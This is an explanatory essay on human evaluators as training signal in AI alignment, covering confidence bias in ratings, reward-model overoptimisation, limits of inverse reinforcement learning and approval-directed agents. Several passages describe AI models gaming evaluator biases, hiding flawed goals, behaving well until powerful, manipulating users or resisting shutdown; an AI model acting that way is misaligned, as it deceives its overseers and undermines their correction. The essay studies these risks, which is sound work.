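# Human evaluators as black-box ground truth in AI alignment

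## What it means to use a person's judgement as ground truth

In machine learning, the ground truth is the standard for deciding whether a system's output is right. For a program that plays Go, the rules of the game provide that standard, and a computer can apply them. Advice and report summaries usually can't be checked this way, so developers ask people to judge them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls these an "algorithmic" and a "human" training signal, and points out that some tasks, such as setting economic policy, are too large for any one person to judge. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, relies heavily on human signals. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) finds human judgement at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data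 to auditing the finished system.

Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer factual questions. One person rates each answer from 0 to 10, and the company adjusts the assistant to produce more answers like those she rates highly. Her ratings follow accuracy fairly well, but she also gives about one extra point to any answer that sounds confident, without knowing that she does this.

The evaluator (sometimes called the "overseer") is the person whose answers, ratings or choices supply the training signal. The company training the assistant treats her as a black box. It sends her answers and collects her ratings without knowing how she reaches them, so it cannot tell whether she checked a date or trusted the tone. The target is what the company wants the assistant to achieve, and the assistant succeeds or fails by that standard. For now, we assume the target is accurate answers. Her rating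 is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target that may not match it.

An evaluator's ratings can be wrong in two ways. She may rate an answer lower when she is tired and higher when she is feeling generous. This is noise, random error that averages out over many ratings. If a single rating is typically off by two points, the average of a hundred independent ratings is typically off by 0.2. If she also gives an extra point to answers that sound confident, that is systematic error. It runs in a consistent direction, so averaging more ratings doesn't reduce it.

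Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the same distinction as an equation. The label that person $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error that comes from the item itself (an ambiguous claim that misleads everybody), $\rho_i$ is a stable tendency of the person, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the effect of passing circumstances such as fatigue. Asking the same person again averages out only $\sigma$. Hiring more people also averages out $\rho$, provided their tendencies point in different directions. Neither step touches an error that everyone makes. So it matters a good deal whether the company's evaluator is unusual in overrating confidence or whether most people do it.

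The evidence suggests that many people judge an answer partly by how confident it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer in an authoritative or a cautious tone, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as a reference. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, although better answers may also sound more assertive. The bias may come more from a dislike of doubt than from a liking for certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against hedges in the human preference data it examined, but no preference for emphatic certainty.

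Tone tracks accuracy too weakly to be a reasonable thing to reward. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which language models got 64% of their hedged answers wrong, compared with 40% of their unhedged ones. A hedge was therefore some indication of error, but three quarters of all the wrong answers had no hedge.

### Three uses of an evaluator

Developers can use a black-box evaluator in three ways, and each of the main proposals in this area relies on one of them.

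- Predict her approval: an approval-directed agent estimates how highly she would rate each action open to it, and takes the action with the highest estimate.
- Imitate her answers: HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH") is an imagined person who can consult copies of themselves, who can do the same, and iterated amplification is a training method that tries to approximate such a team by teaching a system to copy the answers of a person with AI assistants.
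- Fit a score to her choices: a learned reward model takes her picks between pairs of answers and turns them into a number for any new answer, which developers then use to train the assistant.

The extra point for confidence affects each method differently. A system that perfectly predicts her approval will also predict the extra point, and a score fitted to her choices will include it. Real reward models show a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models scored the high-confidence version higher whether or not the answer was the better one in its pair. Imitation avoids this problem because it doesn't use her ratings, but the assistant will copy her own mistakes and her own habits of sounding sure or unsure.

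In all of these uses, the person's judgement limits the system's. Paul Christiano, the researcher behind several of these proposals, wrote in a post on Arbital, a website for explanatory essays, that systems which follow a user's approval, answers or short-term preferences have only as much foresight as the user. He saw this partly as an advantage, because even a rough model of a person is enough to predict that the person would not approve of being harmed. The drawback is that the user has to be wise for the system to act wisely, and much of the later work is an attempt to raise this limit by helping the evaluator.

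### Two readings of a rating

Someone asks the assistant when a certain bridge opened. One possible answer incorrectly states 1932 with no caveat, while another correctly gives 1934 but adds that sources differ. The evaluator doesn't know the date and finds both answers equally plausible, but she gives an extra point for confidence, so she rates the wrong answer 8 and the right one 7.

On the definition reading, "better" means "rated higher by her", so the 1932 answer is better and an assistant that gives it has succeeded. The assistant can fail only by predicting her ratings badly, and the remedy is to collect more of them.

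On the evidence reading, her judgement is fallible evidence about a target that exists apart from it, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. A developer who knows that she rates confident answers one point too high will subtract the point. Both answers then score 7, so her ratings contain no information about which date is right. Paying her for more ratings would be a waste, so the developer should check another source, such as the bridge company's records, and should not train the assistant to prefer the flat answer.

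Hardly anyone would defend the definition reading for the date of a bridge. It is more plausible for a wedding toast, where most of the point is that the client likes it. Moral and political questions are harder, because there are no records to consult and philosophers disagree about whether a careful judgement on them can be mistaken. Chew and colleagues allow for both possibilities in their statistical model. One version has a single true label for each item, and another lets the true label differ from person to person, as it might for hate speech.

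Researchers do not always state which reading they hold, but their set-ups often imply one. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, fits the evidence reading, since it assumes that an AI system's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory even when the rater cannot see it. Christiano and colleagues come closer to the definition reading in their description of iterated amplification, where there is no external measure of a good answer and the objective is only implicit in the person's decisions.

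An intermediate position, which may be called the considered-judgement reading, takes the target to be what the person would conclude after adequate time, information and help. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell write that direct answers fall short of this because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can only think through so much. They suggest that one could define alignment by the answer people would give without these limitations, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) similarly offers HCH as a precise way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a comparable standard for oversight, which is that feedback should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and could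 reflect without limit.

In the bridge example, the considered-judgement and evidence readings lead to the same action. If the evaluator sees the records and learns about her habit, she will presumably prefer the 1934 answer. The readings differ only over whether she could still be wrong after every kind of help. The evidence reading allows that she could, but the considered-judgement reading defines the correct answer as the one she would then give. Nobody can collect a judgement made after unlimited reflection, so a developer who adopts it as the target must still treat ordinary ratings as evidence, in this case of what the person would say in better conditions. Irving and Askell themselves doubt that reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for real people.

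### Goodhart's law and the effect of optimisation

Whether one extra point in ten matters depends on how hard the system searches for high ratings. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The familiar wording, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces to Strathern, is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

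Suppose that one in a hundred of an assistant's answers is confident nonsense that the evaluator would rate 10, and that she never rates any other answer above 9. If the assistant delivers its first draft, users see nonsense one time in a hundred. If it writes a hundred drafts and delivers the one she would rate highest, users see nonsense whenever at least one draft contains it, which has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With a thousand drafts, the probability is more than 99.99%, even though her error rate is the same in all three cases.

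Milder errors do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case in which the proxy equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow a bell curve and the noise averages zero, an answer that scores $r$ points above average on the proxy is, on average, better than average by

$$r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

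points. When quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. The developer will be disappointed, but pushing the proxy higher still helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Errors with a long tail, like the nonsense that earns a 10, favour the harmful kind.

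Drafting many answers and keeping the best is one way to optimise, and reinforcement learning builds a similar pressure into training. The system produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the mapping from what it observes to what it does) so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward comes from a model that developers have fitted to human judgements. The method appeals partly because rating an answer is quicker and cheaper than writing a good one. If confident answers earn higher rewards, the assistant becomes more confident, even without any intention to mislead. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, an RLHF-trained model that sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality.

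Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation pressure rises. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model to stand in for the human, trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. This is overoptimisation, in which the proxy keeps improving while the target gets worse. More data delays the fall, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is a measure of how far training may move the system from its starting point. Because of the logarithm, doubling the useful $K$ means roughly squaring the number of comparisons,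 for example from a thousand to a million.

Both experiments concern the gap between an evaluator and a learned imitation of that evaluator. They define the large model's score as the truth, so neither includes an equivalent of a person who rates confident answers too highly. The gap between evaluator and imitation is the only one on the definition reading, but on the evidence reading there is also a gap between the evaluator and the target. The company in the example could close the first gap completely and still have an assistant that gives the wrong date for the bridge.

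The practical importance of the second gap is easiest to judge from the proposals that rely most on a black-box evaluator and the evidence that most challenges them. A prior question is whether a developer needs to treat the evaluator as a black box, or could infer what a person wants from a complete record of their behaviour. Approval-directed agents, HCH, iterated amplification and learned reward models together cover the three uses, but differ in how much they help the evaluator before relying on the answer. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example from a deployed product whose training signal included users' approval. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend a preference they never stated, raise the question of whether reported preferences are stable enough to serve as a target. Work on evaluators with incomplete or false beliefs addresses a different problem, that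 a person may judge sincerely and consistently without having seen everything the system did.

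## Why a complete record of behaviour does not reveal what a person wants

If developers could work out what people want by watching them, they would not have to assume that anyone's ratings were accurate. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technical attempt to do this. It starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain it. If this worked for people in general, the company with the question-answering assistant could infer its evaluator's values from her behaviour, separate them from her habit of overrating confident answers, and train the assistant on those values alone.

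### The easy goal inference problem

In a 2015 post, Christiano asked whether what a person wants could be inferred from their behaviour, even given unlimited computation and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because it assumes no shortage of data or computing power, and he considered it still wide open.

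An observer with a complete table of what a person would do in every situation could answer many questions that an ordinary observer can't. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on how inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong, give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk. An observer with the table could look up what she would have done had she learned of the closure, and might find that she would have stayed at home. But behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how well they pursue it, and the table records only the combined result.

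This matters little in narrow domains, where people act fairly rationally and a simple account of their errors is about right. Christiano's example was driving from one place to another, and the method has since worked well for route planning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Christiano doubted that the approach would extend to designing a city or running a company.

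### Why a more accurate model gives only a better copy

Developers normally prefer models that predict more accurately. Christiano pointed out that this standard fails when the aim is to do better than the person, because a perfectly accurate model of someone reproduces everything they do, including their mistakes.

Suppose a woman picks cake over fruit at lunch four days out of five. A system that copies her perfectly will bring cake equally often. To choose better for her than she does, it has to know which of her choices were mistakes. Perhaps she prefers cake and picks fruit by accident, in which case the system should always bring cake. Perhaps she is trying to eat less sugar and usually gives in, in which case it should always bring fruit. Or she may like some variety, in which case her current mix is already right.

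An error model is an assumption about how a person's choices depart from what they value. In the cake example, what the system should serve depends on the error model, even though the record of the person's lunches stays the same. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair" in inverse reinforcement learning.

The usual error model is a logistic choice rule. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values that she places on cake and fruit, the probability that she picks cake is

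$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}$$

where $\beta$ stands for her rationality. A large positive $\beta$ means that she nearly always picks what she values more, zero means that she picks at random, and a negative $\beta$ means that she tends to pick what she values less. An 80% rate requires $\beta (V_A - V_B) = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. With a rationality of 1, cake is worth 1.39 more to her than fruit. With a rationality of −1, the gap is −1.39 and fruit is worth more. Both fit the data exactly.

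More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose she also picks fruit over yoghurt 80% of the time. With a rationality of 1, cake is then worth 2.77 more than yoghurt, and the rule predicts that she will pick cake over yoghurt 94% of the time. With a rationality of −1, every gap changes sign, so cake is worth 2.77 less than yoghurt, but the prediction is still 94%.

The formula doesn't establish that she makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use it too, but usually assume that the person always picks the best option and that the researcher can't see everything that affects the choice. On this view, she has a good reason on the days she chooses fruit, such as a large breakfast, and her choices look random only because the researcher can't see those reasons.

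### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that the problem is general. It describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer with perfect information knows the policy $\pi = p(R)$, but not $p$ or $R$ separately.

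Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. The opposite reward function is always available as well. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and a person who competently pursues $R$ behaves exactly like one who pursues $-R$ and gets everything backwards. The woman with a rationality of −1 is a small example.

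A milder ambiguity remains even when an observer already knows how a person turns rewards into choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that no amount of data lets such an observer tell $r(s,a)$ from $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$, where $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is the next one, $\gamma$ is the weight on the future, and $\Phi$ is any bounded score for situations. For instance, someone who enjoys each minute in a café would behave the same way as someone who enjoys arriving and hates leaving. Armstrong and Mindermann note that seeing a rational person in enough different environments can resolve ambiguities about their reward, but that this doesn't necessarily work for an irrational person.

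When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair $(p, R)$ by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program's length, so $(-p, -R)$ is about as simple as $(p, R)$.

The simplest pairs are also useless. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so the person never makes a mistake. Describing either pair takes little more than a copy of the policy. A realistic account has to be longer because it must also specify how strong each bias is, including, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.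 Nobody has proved that a realistic account must be longer, since the term has no formal definition. If this is right, a preference for simplicity makes the problem worse by favouring the useless pairs. A system that adopted the second pair would imitate the person, and Christiano wanted to go beyond imitation.

A system that assumes nothing about a person's rationality could do a lot of harm. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the greatest possible shortfall.

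People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

Asking people which of their choices were mistakes only produces more behaviour, and their answers vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people described their own values. They also cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles after hearing an argument. A developer who relies on such answers needs an error model for them too.

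### Assuming the biases or learning them

The standard normative assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that $\beta$ is positive, so that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This removes the sign problem, but in the cake example it always favours cake, which is the wrong answer for the woman who is trying to give up sugar. It also gives the wrong answer for anyone else who makes the same mistake repeatedly. Rohin Shah, who has tried to learn people's biases from data, explained why in an interview with Daniel Filan. If errors are random, making the same mistake every time would take a long run of bad luck, so the model will tend to infer that the person wanted that outcome.

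Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. After she had waited six days, a model that allowed only for random error assigned a very high probability to the conclusion that she cared less about finishing than about avoiding the work. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, never assigned that conclusion a high probability.

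Choosing the model that best predicts behaviour can still give the wrong account of what a person wants. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate overall. Steinhardt and Evans accept that in practice the details of how someone works may reveal the real goal, but they warn that simpler and less realistic models have sometimes predicted better.

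Assuming a specific bias can also lead a system to the wrong conclusion about what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a two-week paper and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A system that instead assumed a bias towards immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

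Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around a simple grid, and trained a neural network to represent the planner while also inferring the rewards. Without extra assumptions, the inferred rewards were arbitrary, and a system that pursued them earned about zero reward on average. So the researchers assumed that each simulated person planned in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough by itself, because a planner can get everything backwards in every task. They also assumed either that the person was close to optimal or that the true rewards were known for some of the tasks.

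Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss outweighed the benefit. Better networks might recover part of that loss, but they would not remove the need for an assumption. The assumption that people are close to optimal is least plausible where they go wrong most consistently, which is also where correcting their choices would help them most.

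Known rewards are a firmer basis where they exist. Filan mentioned experiments that pay people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also discusses learning from tasks with known rewards, and argues that methods which use behaviour alone inevitably depend on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. But a bias that researchers measure with lottery tickets may not be the one that affects a choice of career, where nobody knows the true rewards.

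No error model will be perfect, so it matters how much a small flaw costs. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Where actions vary continuously, a model of the person can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a further condition, the expected error is bounded:

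$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi) \right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the probabilities $\tilde\pi$ that the model predicts for the true reward. The constant $c$ comes from the condition, which roughly requires that raising the value of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition. But in their experiments, including one with human players of a video game, small flaws in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

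This helps developers who already have roughly the right error model, but it doesn't help them find one, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data could identify the true reward. In the cake example, rationalities of 1 and −1 are far apart by their measure. For someone who values cake 1.39 more than the alternative, the first predicts that they choose cake 80% of the time and the second 20%. Yet each fits the record perfectly once the observer infers the matching values.

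A known bias can make a person's behaviour more informative about what they want. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two nearby rewards is larger, so their path reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from the optimist's path than from the rational person's.

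RLHF also relies on an error model, usually the logistic rule with a single level of rationality for all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the assumed rationality, $\beta$, depend on the response. For example, a lower $\beta$ gives the evaluator's choice less weight when a confident tone is likely to have swayed her. The developer still has to decide which responses get a lower $\beta$, and cannot determine this from the evaluator's choices alone.

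### When an observer can intervene

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which the observer already knows the person's goal. A simulated user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, learns from the results, and tries to succeed as often as possible. The observer sees the choices but not the results, and wants to know whether the user perceives the results correctly.

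Suppose that an option really succeeds with probability $\mu$, and that the user perceives a success as a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. The user then learns as if the option succeeded with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

A user with $\mu = 0.5$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.4$ has $\nu = 0.7$, and behaves exactly like someone with accurate perception and an option that succeeds 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method can use their choices to tell the two apart, however long the record. In simulations with up to 800 choices, their classifiers did no better than chance.

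Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, was easier to detect when the observer could interfere. Biechy and colleagues made one option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up, while biased users tended to discount the failures and stay with it. Between 16 and 27 rounds were enough to separate the groups clearly. The same test fails for some fixed errors of perception, such as those of a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes.

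Christiano's lookup table covers every sequence of observations, so it would already include the results of any such test, but it would still not reveal the person's values. Biechy and colleagues could identify a bias because they assumed what the user wanted and how the user learned, and they note that their guarantees hold only under those assumptions.

### Deliberation as an alternative to inference

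Christiano is pessimistic about finding the right error model. He proposes using the person's policy to drive a process of deliberation, rather than looking for a hidden set of values behind the behaviour. The table records what the woman would say at lunch and what she would say after a week of reading about nutrition and discussing it with people she trusts. A system could follow the conclusions she reaches through that process. She would then decide which of her lunches were mistakes, so the developer would never need to write down a theory of her errors. Iterated amplification is one attempt to approximate such a process.

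This approach also makes the normative assumption that her conclusions after deliberation deserve more weight than her choices at the counter. Most people would probably accept that more readily than any particular value of $\beta$. But it leaves open how she should deliberate, and she might reach different conclusions depending on what she reads first and whom she talks to.

The pseudonymous writer cousin_it raised a different objection, that some desires may never affect behaviour. In the extreme case, a person wants both X and Y, but an internal filter lets only the desire for X affect what they do or say. The desire for Y then leaves no trace in the table and does not influence any deliberation that the table drives, although a study of the person's brain might find it.

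Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how seeing a person's internal reasoning might help reveal what she wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but the steps of her reasoning are different. Someone who could read those steps and knew what each one referred to would know which she wanted, but nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

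Few desires are likely to be as well hidden as Y. The table includes what the person would admit to a close friend, or after years of therapy, so it misses only desires that would stay hidden in every possible situation. Some people would also doubt that an AI system ought to serve a desire that could never affect any choice. A more realistic worry is that an ordinary evaluator would reveal a desire only under conditions that no developer will arrange.

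In a related argument, cousin_it said that a creature could behave exactly like a certain person in all circumstances and still feel different things, and that some of those differences might matter to what is valuable. Shah replied that experience may depend on the algorithm that produces the behaviour, and doubted that a giant lookup table that emulated him would have the experiences he has. Whether the table has experiences would matter a great deal if people meant copies like this to replace them, but it matters little if the table only gives advice, because the advice is the same either way.

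### The argument against black boxes

In 2018 cousin_it made a broader case in *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, after reading many entries for a prize in the field. The post compares alignment to building a bridge across a river, with materials that researchers understand, such as mathematics and computer science, on the near side. Desire, empathy and respect are on the far side, and they would be very useful for the bridge, but nobody knows how they work inside. cousin_it argues that training a neural network to imitate them is an unsafe short cut, because an imitation can pass many tests and still fail later. It might meet an input that exploits its flaws, or behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave.

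One objection in the discussion that followed drew on software design. Engineers often start with components that nobody has specified yet, which is useful as long as each component is easier to build than the whole. The reply was that alignment is closer to fundamental science, where people have to understand each step before taking the next. Christiano's argument gives this reply some support in the case of human values. If a complete account of people's errors is as hard to write as a complete account of their behaviour, then adding a component labelled "what the person really wants" to a design does not make the problem any easier.

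Another objection was that "black box" has two meanings. It can refer to something science does not yet understand, such as desire, or to a trained network whose contents are unreadable. The easy goal inference problem shows the difference. Anyone can read any entry in Christiano's lookup table, yet the table leaves the person's values as obscure as before. Better tools for inspecting a network that predicts an evaluator would therefore not be enough to explain the evaluator.

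The objection most relevant to human evaluators is that a developer may not need to understand everything inside a box if they have a strong argument that it will behave as intended. One participant gave HCH as an example, and contrasted a design that merely contains "a model of human preferences" with one that builds the model by a specified procedure that people have reasons to trust. The reply was that this is possible but very hard. For a black-box evaluator, the developer would have to show that the system predicts the person accurately in untested situations, and that the person's answers in those situations are worth following.

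## Approval-directed agents: taking the action a person would rate highest

An approval-directed agent only has to predict a person's ratings, so it doesn't have to explain the values or errors behind them. Christiano proposed the design in December 2014, and Arbital's *Approval directed agents* includes his description of it.

He calls the person Hugh and the agent Arthur. Hugh is the overseer, and his rating $r(a)$ is the one he would give action $a$ if he considered it at length. Arthur chooses

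$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(a) \,\right]$$

If Arthur could answer questions in ordinary language, approval-direction would take very little code to implement. For each action, a program would ask Arthur how Hugh would rate it from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program would then pick the action with the highest expected rating.

A goal-directed agent instead scores outcomes and takes the action it expects to lead to the best one. Suppose a chess program finds a queen sacrifice that wins twenty moves later. A goal-directed program plays it because it wins, while Arthur plays it only if Hugh would see its merit after long study. Arthur will also miss a move that Hugh would admire if it cannot predict that he would. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions.

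Hugh may still gain a lot from such an agent. Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh can oversee many agents without doing any work. The Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can spend days on a choice that Arthur makes in a second, and can have computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next. Billions of sensible small choices could produce better chess than Hugh could play himself.

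In a later Arbital post, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gave another reason for rating actions. Hugh can rate an action well enough to guide Arthur if he knows what Arthur knows, whereas rating a whole future might require knowledge that humanity does not yet have. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and Arthur's evidence makes box A 70% likely. If Hugh has the same evidence and at least as much time to think, he will favour box A too, so Arthur loses nothing by predicting Hugh's opinion instead of the diamond's location. Knowing everything Arthur knows is a demanding condition, however, and Christiano considers it a key open question whether AI assistants can help a person understand everything an AI system knows.

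### The bridge example

How Hugh assigns ratings matters even when he knows the right answer. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0.

If the bridge will hold, driving across is best and gets a 1. If it will collapse, driving gets a 0 and taking a detour gets a 1. Arthur therefore expects a rating of 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for the detour, and drives. It would make the same choice if the detour took only one extra minute and a collapse would kill everyone in the car, because Hugh's ratings show which action is best but not by how much.

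Christiano suggests two remedies. Hugh can make his ratings reflect the size of the loss. If the detour is a thousandth as bad as a collapse, he rates the detour 0.999 whether or not the bridge will hold. Hugh can also judge Arthur by what it knew, and give driving across the bridge a high rating only if Arthur had established that the bridge was safe.

| How Hugh rates | Driving, if the bridge holds | Driving, if it collapses | Expected rating for driving | Expected rating for the detour |
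|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action 1, all others 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| By size of loss | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| By what Arthur knew | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When Hugh rates by size of loss, Arthur takes the detour whenever the loss from it is less than 1% of the loss from a collapse, as a sensible driver would. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies and will find this easier if he understands what Arthur is thinking. He adds that in high-stakes situations Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur's prediction is correct, so that Arthur also consults him when its prediction is wrong.

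Christiano treats Arthur's decision to drive as a failure and changes the ratings to prevent it. Yet under the original rule, Hugh makes no mistakes and Arthur predicts his ratings as well as anyone could with its information, so the decision would be a success if the rating were the target. Christiano must therefore be judging the ratings by how well they lead Arthur to act as Hugh would want.

### The claimed advantages

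Christiano argues that approval-direction locks in very few design decisions. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal or a bad theory of how to make decisions may never correct the mistake on its own. Arthur can change its reasoning, its design and even its overseer if Hugh would approve. If Hugh would rate shutting down highest, Arthur shuts down, even if it believes it could serve him better by continuing to run.

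The developers still have to commit to a definition of Hugh. If they accidentally specify a different overseer, that overseer will have a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to the real Hugh, who would otherwise notice the error and fix it. Christiano thought this unlikely, because a failed attempt to describe Hugh would probably not describe another being of similar intelligence.

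He also expects the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will behave half-heartedly and somebody will soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. This argument is convincing if Hugh's carelessness makes his ratings vague, but less so if it makes him favour whatever looks good at first glance, because Arthur will then choose actions whose faults people are slow to notice.

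Christiano later extended the argument to a broader class he called act-based agents. These include approval-directed agents, imitation learners (which do what the user would tell them to do) and narrow value learners (which do what the user would prefer them to do). All three follow the user's short-term preferences about actions. A chess player, for example, may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game and live a fulfilling life, and an act-based agent works from the preferences near the start of that list. On Arbital, he compares good behaviour to the bottom of a huge crater. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will eventually lead it to the right behaviour.

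Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, disagreed. In Christiano's account of the objection, an AI that predicts people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some measure of value. If it had the measure slightly wrong, it might kill its users because doing so scored highest. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of human approval. He conceded that the error might look comical only to humans, but he stood by his argument.

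Ryan Carey raised a different problem in the same discussion. If the agent chooses from the range of things people ordinarily do, most actions near a good one may well be good. But an agent that searches all possible actions for the highest score may find a strange one far outside that range, where its prediction of the user's approval is badly wrong. Even if Christiano's crater is as wide as he believes, such a search could select an action outside it.

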